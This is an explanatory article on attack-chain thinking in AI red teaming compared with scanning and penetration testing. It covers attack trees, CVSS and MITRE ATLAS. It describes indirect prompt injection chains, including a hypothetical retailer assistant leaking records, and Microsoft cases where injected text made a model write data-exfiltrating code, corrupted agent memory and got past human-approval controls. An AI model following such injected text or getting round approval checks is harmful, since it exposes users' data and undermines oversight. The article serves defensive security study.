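# Attack-chain thinking in AI red teaming, compared with vulnerability scanning and penetration testing

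## What scanners, penetration tests and red teams each do

Vulnerability scanning, penetration testing and red teaming are among the most common ways to test software security, and all three probe the software much as an attacker would. A vulnerability scanner automatically checks a system against a stored list of known weaknesses or test inputs. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope. A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker pursuing a goal, to show what that attacker could achieve. In all three cases, a weakness is any property of a system that an attacker can use, such as a coding error, a setting, a permission or, in software that contains an AI model, a tendency of the model.

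An attacker who wants a company's customer list, for example, often needs to exploit more than one weakness to get it. An attack chain is a sequence of steps that ends in harm, where each step makes the next one possible. Attack-chain thinking means starting with the attacker and the harm, then working out which combination of weaknesses would let the attacker cause it. Security teams worked this way long before language models existed. AI developers have since borrowed their vocabulary, but do not all use it to mean the same thing.

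### The three practices compared

| | Vulnerability scanner | Penetration test | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which known weaknesses are present? | Which weaknesses in this scope can testers use, and how far do they lead? | Could this attacker reach this goal, and would the defenders notice? |
| Starting information | A database of known weaknesses and a set of machines, sometimes with administrator passwords | An agreed scope, plus what an outsider or an employee would know | A threat model: who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they could reach |
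| What ends the work | The last check on the list | The end of the agreed period, or a point where going further would cause damage | Reaching the goal, or an end that the parties agree |
| What the report contains | Matches, each with its own risk rating | Confirmed weaknesses, risk ratings and fixes | Routes that worked and failed, goals reached and missed, the defenders' response, root causes |

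*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for federal agencies, is still the standard American reference on vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. According to the guide, a scanner identifies the operating systems and main applications on each machine and checks them against a database of known vulnerabilities. It mostly finds outdated versions, missing patches and wrong settings. A scanner that runs on the machine itself with administrator rights finds more detail than one that probes across the network.

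Scanners are good at finding what Scarfone and colleagues call "surface" vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that exist in isolation from any others. They warn that several low-risk weaknesses can add up to a higher risk, and that a scanner that rates each one low may leave the assessor "falsely confident". Scanners can also rate a risk too high. A scanner may mark a file server as a moderate risk because it would send passwords unencrypted, even though the server is public and uses no passwords. In both cases, the scanner has no information about what the machine is for or what lies behind it.

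The same guide defines penetration testing as "security testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks". It has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting, which runs throughout. In planning, the organisation and the testers settle the goals and the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may touch, how they must behave and whom they tell. Most importantly, testers move back and forth between discovery and attack. A single successful exploit often gives them less than full control, so they return to discovery with their new access or information and try again. Testers playing an outsider may start with only a range of network addresses, while those playing an insider get the access of an ordinary employee or, occasionally, an administrator. Because penetration testing is expensive and can break live systems, the guide suggests that once a year may be enough,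 with scans in between.

The US government defines a red team as a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation. This definition comes from a 2022 glossary for national security systems and is reproduced in NIST's *red team* entry. A red team's purpose is to show the harm that successful attacks would cause and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes both the red team's activity and the defence in one such exercise. CISA attacked an infrastructure organisation, at that organisation's request, to assess how well it detected and responded to intrusions.

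That definition doesn't specify a procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets one out in much more detail, but binds only the financial sector. An intelligence provider first studies who might attack the institution, why, and by what methods. The institution then selects at least three scenarios. For each scenario, the testers write down the attacker's motive and goals, the business function under attack, the expected path, and the "flags", the agreed targets they will try to reach. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks and takes place on live systems, and almost nobody on the staff knows about it.

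If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test may grant a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the testers can try the later steps of the chain even when an early defence has held. This is sensible, but it means that a captured flag does not always prove that a real attacker would have captured it unaided. The European Commission therefore requires the testers' report to list every leg-up, the flags reached and missed, and the paths that succeeded and failed. The defenders then write their own report, and the two sides replay the attack together.

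Penetration testers chain weaknesses together, as red teams do. Scarfone and colleagues state that most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one of them would. The European Commission describes conventional penetration tests more narrowly, saying that they often examine "a single system or environment in isolation" and leave out the people and processes around it. The two accounts are compatible, because testers can combine three weaknesses inside one application and still miss a route that runs through the help desk. NIST's later catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, makes a similar distinction, with red team exercises extending penetration testing to attempts to compromise an organisation's mission and business functions.

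Even so, the labels don't reliably describe the work. The 2008 guide allows penetration testers to deceive staff and enter buildings, and it lists defenders' ability to detect an attack as something a test can measure. The European regulation calls its red team exercise "threat-led penetration testing". A better guide is whether the work began with a list of systems to examine or with an attacker and that attacker's goal.

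The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In later American simulations of the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. By the early 1970s the US Navy had a standing programme to look for weaknesses in its own missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes this programme as one of the Pentagon's longest-established red teams.

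### What changes when the product contains an AI model

An AI-enabled product is software that combines an AI model with other components, such as databases, accounts, tools and web services. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) recommends that testers begin with an inventory of these components. The inventory includes the data sources and training data, the models and their versions, the environment they run in, and the applications and interfaces that call them.

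A retailer's website might have a help assistant that uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their orders. The system also includes the retailer's written instructions to the model, a store of help articles, a database of customer records, the account the assistant uses to read that database, the customer sign-in page, and the employees who take over difficult cases. The model cannot open a customer record by itself. It produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the record.

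This arrangement is exposed to prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of the record as text, and nothing in that text establishes with certainty whose instructions it should follow. Developers can train a model to put the retailer's instructions first, but it may not always do so, whereas a database enforces permissions by rejecting any request that lacks the right to read a record. Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads, such as a document or an e-mail, so the user may have done nothing wrong and seen nothing odd.

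Harguess and Ward treat prompt injection and "jailbreaking" as one tactic, writing prompts that get past a model's safety mechanisms. For AI-enabled products, it helps to distinguish the two. Jailbreaking gets a model to give an answer its developer meant it to refuse, and any harm comes from the answer itself. The harm from a prompt injection depends mostly on what the model is connected to. The same injected text might produce a silly reply from a model that can only chat, but a leak of personal data from one that can read customer records. To rate the weakness, a tester therefore has to examine the systems connected to the model as well as the model itself.

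### Three kinds of scanning

In AI security the word "scanning" now covers three separate activities.

One kind of assessment applies the network and software scanning described above to the machines and libraries around the model. Harguess and Ward extend it to some AI-specific settings. A scanner might check whether the model's interface validates user input, whether developers have switched off debugging functions that expose the model's internals, and whether the model's management page requires a login. This scanning has the same limit as ordinary scanning. Harguess and Ward write that such an assessment might record an outdated machine-learning library without showing how that library could lead to a break-in.

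Another kind of scanning checks model files. Developers often download a model as a file of numerical parameters, and some file formats can also carry program code that runs when a computer loads the model. Peterson (2025), in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, compares the danger to opening an infected e-mail attachment and the scan to antivirus software. Peterson, who works for a company that sells AI security products, claims that a scan gives a definitive verdict of safe or unsafe. That claim is too strong, because Peterson also concedes that these scans are limited to known threats. A clean result means that the file matched no known pattern. It doesn't show how the model will answer a question, because the scan doesn't involve putting questions to the model.

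The remaining kind of scanner sends stored test prompts to a language model and passes each reply to an evaluator, which decides whether the attempt succeeded. The evaluator may be a set of rules or a second language model. The scanner usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their stated aim. Any mistakes the evaluator makes carry over into this rate. The comparison with antivirus software does not hold here, because a patch is either installed or missing, whereas a language model may give different replies to the same prompt, as Peterson points out. A prompt that fails once may therefore succeed later.

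A company that has done any one of these can truthfully say it has scanned its AI, so a customer would learn little from the claim.

### Two meanings of "AI red teaming"

"AI red teaming" can mean testing a model's answers or testing the whole product that contains the model.

The first meaning became widely known in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The challenges included getting a model to state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem with confidence or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, objected soon afterwards that this kind of red teaming might not involve hacking in the older sense. It noted that some experts saw prompting as closer to stress testing. It also argued that the narrow meaning favours safety, the reduction of harm from misuse and malfunction,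 over security, the defence of a system against malicious actors. A prompting contest is not set up to find ways to steal the model itself or take data through a plug-in connected to it.

The term "AI red teaming" is still ambiguous. In 2025 Peterson described it as "all about the behavior of the model", while Harguess and Ward used it for a covert, goal-driven attack on an AI system and its supporting infrastructure, which could enter through company staff or connected systems, among other routes. Majumdar and colleagues try to resolve the ambiguity by calling examination of the model micro-level red teaming and examination of the system macro-level red teaming. The macro level covers seven stages of the system's life, from the first decision to build it until its retirement, and reviewers start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues think current practice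 focuses far too much on the model.

They also dislike the adversarial framing and want red teams to spend less effort on capturing flags and more on questioning the assumptions behind a design. The Defense Science Board had already counted devil's advocates as red teams, alongside surrogate adversaries. But questioning a design yields different evidence from breaking into the finished product, and only a break-in shows that a particular attack chain works. Surrogate adversaries are therefore the relevant red teams to compare with scanners and penetration tests.

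### The help assistant under each practice

Suppose that the retailer commissions every one of these tests. The findings below are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

The network and software scanner reports that the assistant's web server runs an outdated library with a known flaw, rates the risk as medium, and recommends an update. The model-file scanner reports no known malicious code. The prompt-sending scanner reports an attack success rate of a few per cent and lists the replies its evaluator marked as failures. None of these reports mentions customer records unless a stored prompt included a request for one and the scanner was testing the live assistant instead of the bare model.

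A red team in the narrow sense, which tests the model's answers, reports that the assistant can be made to insult customers and invent a refund policy. These are real problems for a retailer. But if the team tested the model without its database, it could not have found that records were exposed.

The penetration testers, whose scope is the assistant and its interfaces, report that one signed-in customer could obtain another customer's address and order history. They confirm this with test accounts and trace it to the assistant's database account, which can read every record but needs only the record of the customer in the conversation. They rate the finding high and recommend narrowing the account's permissions.

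The red team in the wider sense starts by assuming an attacker, in this case a fraud ring that wants customer details in bulk and has no inside help. Its report traces the attack from an ordinary customer account, through the assistant's excessive permission, to several thousand records leaving the company over four days. A monitoring system raised an alert on the second day, but an employee closed it as a false alarm because no procedure covered unusual behaviour by the assistant. The team also describes two other routes it tried and explains why they failed. It first recommends the same narrower permission that the penetration testers asked for, which would break the chain even if the model remained open to prompt injection. Its second recommendation concerns the procedure for alerts, which was outside the penetration testers' scope and is not in any scanner's database.

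## Why several small weaknesses can add up to a serious attack

The fraud ring in the retailer example had to combine two weaknesses, a model that followed injected text and a database account with more access than it needed. Even a complete list of weaknesses doesn't show which ones can be combined. Security researchers developed several ways to find these combinations, most of them long before language models existed.

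### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that puts an attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the ways of reaching it. It developed from the threat tree, which starts from a feared event. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) credits the threat tree to Weiss. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explained the attack tree method to programmers using the example of a safe.

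A thief can pick the safe's lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that it is easy to open later. Learning the combination branches into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. Schneier calls the points where alternatives meet OR nodes. An AND node joins steps that are all necessary. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

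The analyst assigns a value to each step at the bottom of the tree and then works upwards. Schneier gives rules for possibility and cost, and mentions that the values can also be probabilities. The rules for probability follow from ordinary arithmetic.

| Value | OR node: any one step is enough | AND node: every step is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if at least one step is possible | Possible only if all the steps are possible |
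| Cost | The cost of the cheapest step | The sum of the costs |
| Probability of success | The highest probability, if the attacker picks one step | The product of the probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps worked |

If the attacker can try several alternatives, an OR node is more likely to succeed than its best branch alone. For two independent alternatives with success probabilities *p* and *q*, the node's probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

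If attackers prefer cheap methods, as the cost rule assumes, a countermeasure on one branch protects the goal only up to the cost of the next-cheapest branch. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way for a thief with no special equipment to open a safe is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person for that amount instead.

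In the retailer's tree, the branch through the assistant is an AND node, so narrowing the database account's permissions is enough to close it. The fraud ring may still have other branches, such as bribing an employee.

The branches that matter depend on the attacker, so a red team begins with a threat model. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept expensive attacks and the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. The values in the tree also need research, and Schneier's own are only illustrations. The tree will also lack any attack that nobody thought of. Schneier recommends giving it to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

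### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose an attack needs three steps in order, and the steps succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009, or just under one in a hundred. A defender with limited time might reasonably postpone dealing with this attack.

If the attacker can try the last step 50 times, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 0.64. Repeated attempts alone raise the whole chain's chance of success to about 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.29.

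Language models are vulnerable to repeated attempts because their replies vary and trying again often takes almost no effort or money. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time can therefore be much more serious than it looks if nothing limits the number of attempts.

The number of attempts also affects which repair helps most. Halving the success rate of each attempt at the last step, from 0.02 to 0.01, reduces the chain's probability from 0.29 to about 0.18. Halving the middle step, from 0.5 to 0.25, reduces it to about 0.14. Stopping the attacker after five attempts reduces it to about 0.04, even with all three weaknesses left in place. The chain's probability can't exceed 0.45 however many attempts the attacker makes, because the attacker gets through the first two steps only 45% of the time.

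Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. Failures often have a common cause. If an attack always works against 2% of products and never works against the rest, its average success rate is 2%, but repeating it doesn't help, and the chain's probability of success stays at 0.009. Attackers also learn from failure. If an attacker has 50 options, exactly one of which works, and crosses off each failure, then each attempt has, viewed from the start, a 2% chance of being the successful one. The attacker is nevertheless certain to succeed by the fiftieth attempt, which raises the chain's probability to 0.45. The same measured rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any chain probability from 0.009 to 0.45. Defenders learn too, and may block the attacker's account after the tenth attempt.

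The steps can depend on one another too. Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if 0.5 is the chance that the middle step works once the first has worked. A tester who measures each step separately, on a fresh system, may get a different figure. For instance, an alert during the first step could make the next one harder, while an attacker with the skill for one step probably has the skill for the next. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes one family of models that uses Bayesian networks, which let the probability of one event depend on others. These models represent the problem better, but they require estimating more probabilities.

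### What CVSS scores leave out

Vulnerability scanners often report a score from 0 to 10 for each finding, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains the system. The base score reflects how an attacker reaches a flaw, how hard it is to exploit, what access or user help the attacker needs, and how much damage follows. An organisation can adjust the score for its own systems and for evidence that attackers are using the flaw, but public databases typically provide only the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

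FIRST tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker could do. In one of its examples, a stranger can make a web server reveal the administrator's password. Analysts count the loss of the password but not what the stranger could do with it, because they can't tell from the flaw's description whether there is anywhere to log in. In another example, an ordinary user of a machine can obtain the same password, and analysts count full control because the user could log back in as the administrator. This rule is sensible for a score that has to apply to every network, but a red team working on one network can find out whether there is a login page.

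CVSS rates flaws individually, but FIRST also gives guidance on "vulnerability chaining". An analyst may score a chain by combining the easiest access conditions and the worst impact found among its flaws, and should also list each flaw with its own score. FIRST illustrates this with two flaws. One lets a remote stranger run code with limited effects if a user interacts with it. The other gives complete control, but only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Exploiting the first flaw gives the stranger the local access that the second requires, so the chain is scored like a single flaw that gives a remote stranger complete control.

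That score is more informative than two separate ones, but the method has gaps. It does not lower the score for the chance that an extra step will fail. Applied literally, it also cannot rate a chain's impact above that of its highest-impact flaw. Two flaws that each leak half of a password might both be rated low-impact, and so would the chain, even though together they leak the whole password. An analyst must also work out which flaws combine before applying the method. In the retailer's case, that would be difficult from scores alone, because the excessive permission is a setting in one company's database, not a flaw in a published program.

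### Attack graphs

An attack graph is meant to find these combinations of weaknesses automatically. It consists of the states a network can be in during an attack, the possible moves between them, the states where an attack can start, and the states in which the intruder has succeeded. Any path from a starting state to a success state is an attack.

Red teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. Sheyner and colleagues, who published an automatic method in 2002, called this tedious, error-prone and impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprinted their work.

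The method begins with a scanner, which finds the flaws on each machine. The analyst adds which machines can connect to which, and describes what each type of attack step requires and what it changes. The analyst then states a rule that the network should never break, such as "an intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine". A model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a rule, finds every state that an intruder can reach and that can lead to the rule being broken. Those states and the moves between them make up the graph.

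Sheyner and colleagues tried this with four types of attack step on a network of two machines behind a firewall. An intrusion detector monitored traffic coming in from outside, but not traffic between the two machines. The program produced a graph of the routes an intruder could use to take over the database machine without raising an alarm. Analysts can use such a graph to decide where to put another detector.

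The researchers proved that the graph includes every attack possible in the model of the network, but the proof doesn't extend to the real network. If the scanner misses a flaw, or the analyst leaves out a connection or a type of attack, the graph leaves out every route that depends on it. AI-enabled products are harder to model because the analyst would have to specify the conditions under which a prompt injection works. In the graph, a step is available whenever its conditions hold, and that rule doesn't fit an AI model that responds differently to the same prompt.

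Probabilities can represent some of this uncertainty. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing treat the graph as a series of choices with uncertain results and calculate the intruder's chance of success. But their calculation needs the likelihood of each attack, so it has the same problems as the three-step example.

Size is another difficulty, because twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a network give about a million possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. Sheyner and colleagues reduced the problem by storing sets of states in a compact form and keeping only states that lead to the intruder's goal. Analysts can simplify further by assuming that intruders never lose access once they gain it, which makes the order of many steps irrelevant. Even so, success with two machines is weak evidence that the method would work on a large company's network,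 and it doesn't show whether the graphs predict real attacks. To test that, researchers would have to draw graphs in advance and compare them with the routes that intruders later took.

### The kill chain and MITRE's catalogues

Attack trees and attack graphs describe routes through a particular system, whereas a kill chain describes stages that many intrusions have in common. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from the US military, which uses it for the process of finding and striking a target. Writing for the defence company Lockheed Martin, they divided an intrusion into seven phases:

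1. **Reconnaissance:** the intruder researches and selects a target.
2. **Weaponization:** the intruder builds malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. **Delivery:** the intruder sends it, for example by e-mail.
4. **Exploitation:** the code runs, usually by means of a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. **Installation:** the intruder sets up a lasting way back in.
6. **Command and control:** the compromised machine opens a channel to the intruder.
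7. **Actions on objectives:** the intruder does what the attack was for, such as copying data.

Hutchins and colleagues developed the model to help defenders. They argue that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because the intruder has to complete every phase. They illustrate this with three attempts by the same attackers over seven months, all of which failed. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and in the process discovered an exploit that was new to them. In March the attackers reused that exploit but got past the earlier defences by changing how they packaged and delivered it. By June the defenders had protections covering the phases from weaponization to command and control.

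The example is a good reason to study failed attacks. It is also another reason to doubt that repeated attempts are independent, since both sides changed their methods between attempts. But Hutchins and colleagues offer it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often defenders win. They also assume in their phases that an intruder installs malicious code on a machine. A prompt injection may install nothing, and other researchers have since drawn up kill chains specifically for it.

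A kill chain gives the order of an attack but little detail about methods. *Adversary Models*, a course page at Portland State University, explains that technique catalogues add this detail by describing the specific actions an attacker takes at each stage. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are purposes such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The October 2026 edition for company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

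MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI-enabled products. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS draws on real-world attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. One case is an attack on a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, which caused losses of more than $77 million. In *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, the security company Expel counted 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques as of August 2026. These totals date quickly because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They also report that one project with MITRE's partner companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

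These catalogues give testers a shared vocabulary, but they list techniques individually, not as chains. A team that tries each technique once is checking weaknesses one at a time, as a scanner does. MITRE has a separate tool, Attack Flow, which defenders use to turn evidence from an incident into a connected sequence of steps.

### When one severe flaw matters more than a chain

There is a good case for worrying less about chains, because every additional step is another chance for the attack to fail. Ten steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only about 35% of the time, and ten steps that each work half the time will all work about once in a thousand attempts. A severe flaw that a stranger can exploit directly over the internet doesn't depend on a series of steps succeeding. If a scanner finds one, the company should fix it before drawing up attack trees.

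Defenders can stop an attack chain by removing any one step it needs, without repairing every weakness in it. If several chains need the same step, one repair stops them all. For example, if one chain needs steps A, B and C, another needs D, B and E, and a third needs F and B, preventing B stops all three.

With hundreds of chains, there may be no step common to all of them. The defender then wants the smallest set of steps that includes at least one from every chain. Jha and colleagues proved that finding this set is equivalent to a standard computer science problem called minimum hitting set. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, describe the defender's problem as NP-complete, meaning no known exact method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. They therefore settle for approximate answers. A simple approximation is to prevent the step that appears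 in the most chains, then repeat with the remaining chains until none are left.

In its *OpenClaw Investigation*, MITRE (2026) combined several attacks on OpenClaw into one graph to find techniques that recurred. OpenClaw is an AI agent, which is an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. The recurring techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on products like OpenClaw may exploit trust, configuration and autonomy, and not only low-level bugs.

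That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Security researchers carried out all four attacks that MITRE summarises, so the graph shows where those researchers' methods overlapped. Criminals might choose other methods. A technique can also recur without being necessary. If an attacker can easily substitute another technique, blocking the common one won't stop the attack.

To remove a step that several chains share, a defender therefore first needs to know the chains, including the alternatives at each point. Severity scores are a poor guide to which step to remove. In the retailer's case, that step was the database permission, which had no score because none of the scanners reported it.

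## How AI red teams reason from attacker and harm to weakness

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and the team applies attack-chain thinking to both models and products. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, and it published an account of this work in January 2025. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of these products were models. The rest were applications and features (45%), plug-ins (16%) and "copilots", Microsoft's name for AI assistants (15%).

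### The five parts of an operation

Microsoft's testers describe their operations under five headings. They illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's e-mails.

| Part | What the testers record | In the e-mail illustration |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The e-mail assistant |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods used in each | An indirect prompt injection, hidden in an e-mail to the user |
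| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model does not reliably distinguish instructions from the text it is summarising |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer |

The hidden text makes the assistant put a malicious link in its summary, and the harm depends on where that link leads. The testers take the names of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS where possible.

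Recording weakness and impact separately helps because an attack can exploit a weakness without causing harm. A prompt-sending scanner might count the attack as a success once the link appears in the summary, but the scammer still needs the user to click it, and the computer's defences may then block whatever it leads to. Naming an actor is also useful because testers who try out prompts all day can easily forget to ask who would send them. Critics say that much AI red teaming has no threat model.

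### Working backwards from the impact

Microsoft's team recommends listing the possible impacts first, then working backwards along the paths an attacker could take to each one. The team argues that this makes findings more likely to concern real risks. For example, a company might use the same language model to help people write fiction and to summarise patients' medical records. The model has the same weaknesses in both products, but a failure with the medical records could do far more damage.

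In the e-mail illustration, suppose the harm is malicious software on an employee's computer. For that to happen, the employee has to open a link. Before that, the assistant has to display the link so that the employee can click it and has some reason to trust it. Earlier still, the model has to follow the scammer's text, and the product has to pass the model an e-mail from a stranger. Testers can check each of these steps, and most don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. The developers could, for example, remove links from summaries unless they lead to approved sites. A tester who began with a collection of prompt injections might have recommended only a model that is harder to fool.

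Working backwards from the harm also reduces the search. A catalogue of 100 techniques gives a million possible sequences of three, most of which do not lead to the harm. Sheyner and colleagues pruned their attack graphs in much the same way, but they could prove that the graphs included every route in the model. A red team relies on judgement and has no such proof.

The main drawback is that testers will look only for harms that someone has thought of. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells developers to identify what a product could do that would harm customers, online or physically. This is a sensible way to list harms, but the list will have gaps. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that, for a classification published that April, the red team catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents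 and consulted staff from several research and product groups. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another twelve months of testing. The testing confirmed some of the team's predictions, disproved others and turned up failures nobody had anticipated. A red team should therefore leave some time to explore a product without a particular harm in mind.

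Testers can also combine the two directions. In the guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), they first develop attack scenarios, then try individual prompts, and then attack the entire system. The scenarios give testers a reason to try certain steps, and the prompt tests show which ones are feasible.

### A chain of weaknesses and a single outdated component

Microsoft's team calls for a "system-level adversarial mindset", which means looking at the whole product as an attacker would, including the parts that aren't AI. An attacker who wants data has no reason to choose a clever attack on the model over an easy one on the software around it, and may use both.

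In one operation, the testers got a product to reveal some of its internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a program that called those functions and, when run, sent private user data out of the product. Revealing function names does no harm by itself, and a program does little damage if it can't reach anything valuable. The harm came from the combination, and the developers could have prevented it by denying generated programs access to private data.

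Another operation needed only one weakness. An application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated component with a known security flaw. An attacker could have gained access to internal resources by submitting a file. The team includes the case as a reminder that AI products still have ordinary security flaws.

An ordinary software scanner could probably have flagged that component from its version number, for much less than a red team costs. It would have been less able to show that strangers could send files to the component, or what they could reach through it, but the owner didn't need to know the full impact to install the update that fixed it. The first operation is a better argument for red teaming, because no database of known flaws would list that combination of functions, model and permissions.

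Chains are more prominent in the team's later work on AI agents. Microsoft reports that indirect prompt injection was the most reliable entry point. Testers often combined it with corrupting an agent's memory, the information it keeps between sessions. This matters when estimating the risk from repeated attempts, because an injection that succeeds once can keep influencing the agent in later sessions. Testers also often bypassed the controls meant to make an agent ask a person for approval. Several chains needed no human action after the user started the agent, and ended with stolen data or access to further systems.

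Many of the highest-impact chains depended on details of the product's design that the testers had extracted from the agent, often just by asking. A penetration tester would recognise this as reconnaissance. An attacker can use a list of an agent's tools, which might look harmless on its own, to work out which later steps are worth trying.

Microsoft describes the frequency of these findings in words such as "high" and "very high", without counts. Its 2025 account is also limited, because it presents only five case studies from more than 80 operations. The team chose which cases to publish, and an operation that found only an outdated library is less likely to make a good story. Readers therefore cannot tell whether most operations ended that way.

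The published cases also lack a comparison group. Measuring what the red team added would require scanning the same products, or giving them to penetration testers for the same amount of time, and comparing the findings. The cases show that skilled testers can complete such chains, but not how often a red team finds a serious attack that a cheaper method would have missed. Microsoft could partly answer this by publishing, for every operation, which weaknesses each finding required and which of them a scanner had already reported.

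Microsoft also states that testing a model alone will not reveal some of these chains. This claim is easier to accept without an experiment, because an attacker can't corrupt memory or misuse tools that a model doesn't have. However, it is an argument for testing the complete product, which a scanner can also do.

### What attackers want and what they will pay for it

An attack path through a product matters most if an attacker would want to use it and has the means to do so. Academic research on attacking machine learning has often paid little attention to either condition. Many researchers study attacks that use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output. An attacker can use gradients to find a change that people hardly notice but that makes the model give the wrong answer. This usually requires either access to the model's internal parameters or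 many queries to estimate the gradients.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simpler tactics than computing gradients. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which needed an expert's judgement.

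Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small set and published screenshots of 100 pages that had evaded the detector. They describe the pages as relying on low-effort techniques known for decades, and they found no evidence that anyone had computed a gradient.

The title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is stronger than this evidence supports, and Apruzzese and colleagues write that "we cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample could also have missed the most successful attacks, because it included only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A page altered skilfully enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence would have been left out. Still, methods that took little effort worked against a commercial detector, which gives criminals little reason to use more laborious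 ones.

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays people by the hour might well prefer the third-place team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost in money, and none counted human time.

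The human effort an attack requires may have fallen since then. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, expects attackers to use AI for some of this work. In its scoring guide for AI agents, OWASP argues that AI systems can quickly turn a description of a weakness into a working attack. A red team that rules out a route because it would take a specialist several weeks should therefore recheck that estimate before each test.

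Attackers also have to get past more than the model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that involve many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Attackers may not find out immediately whether an attempt has failed or which layer stopped it, which makes it harder for them to learn from failures.

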